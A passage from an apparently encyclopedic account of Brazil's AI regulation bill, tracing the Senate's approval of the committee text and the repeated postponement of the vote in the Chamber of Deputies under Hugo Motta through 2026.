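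The full Senate voted on 10 December, although party leaders had requested a special session to debate the bill. The PL, the PT and the Progressistas had each asked for a separate vote on one amendment. After all such requests were withdrawn, the Senate approved the committee's text and rejected the 31 remaining floor amendments. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta voted against the bill. The committee's substitute replaced Pacheco's wording, so the text sent to the deputies already differed from the jurists' draft.

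### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. A special committee of deputies took it up, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In early June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He argued that freedom could coexist with some form of accountability.

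Motta gave up that timetable on 9 June. He said the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). Prior agreement makes sense because, under the constitution, the senators could otherwise undo the deputies' changes. It also gives the Senate influence over the Chamber's text before the deputies vote on it.

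By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to follow the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. On 1 October, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

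On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the summer recess. In the statement quoted in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara fará esforço concentrado nas três semanas que antecedem o recesso*, he promised votes on pending bills and named the 2027 budget as a priority, but did not mention AI. The deputies fast-tracked 16 bills that day, including one on taxing data-centre services, according to Grandi (2026) in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*. The recess is due to begin on 23 December, and the newly elected Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027.
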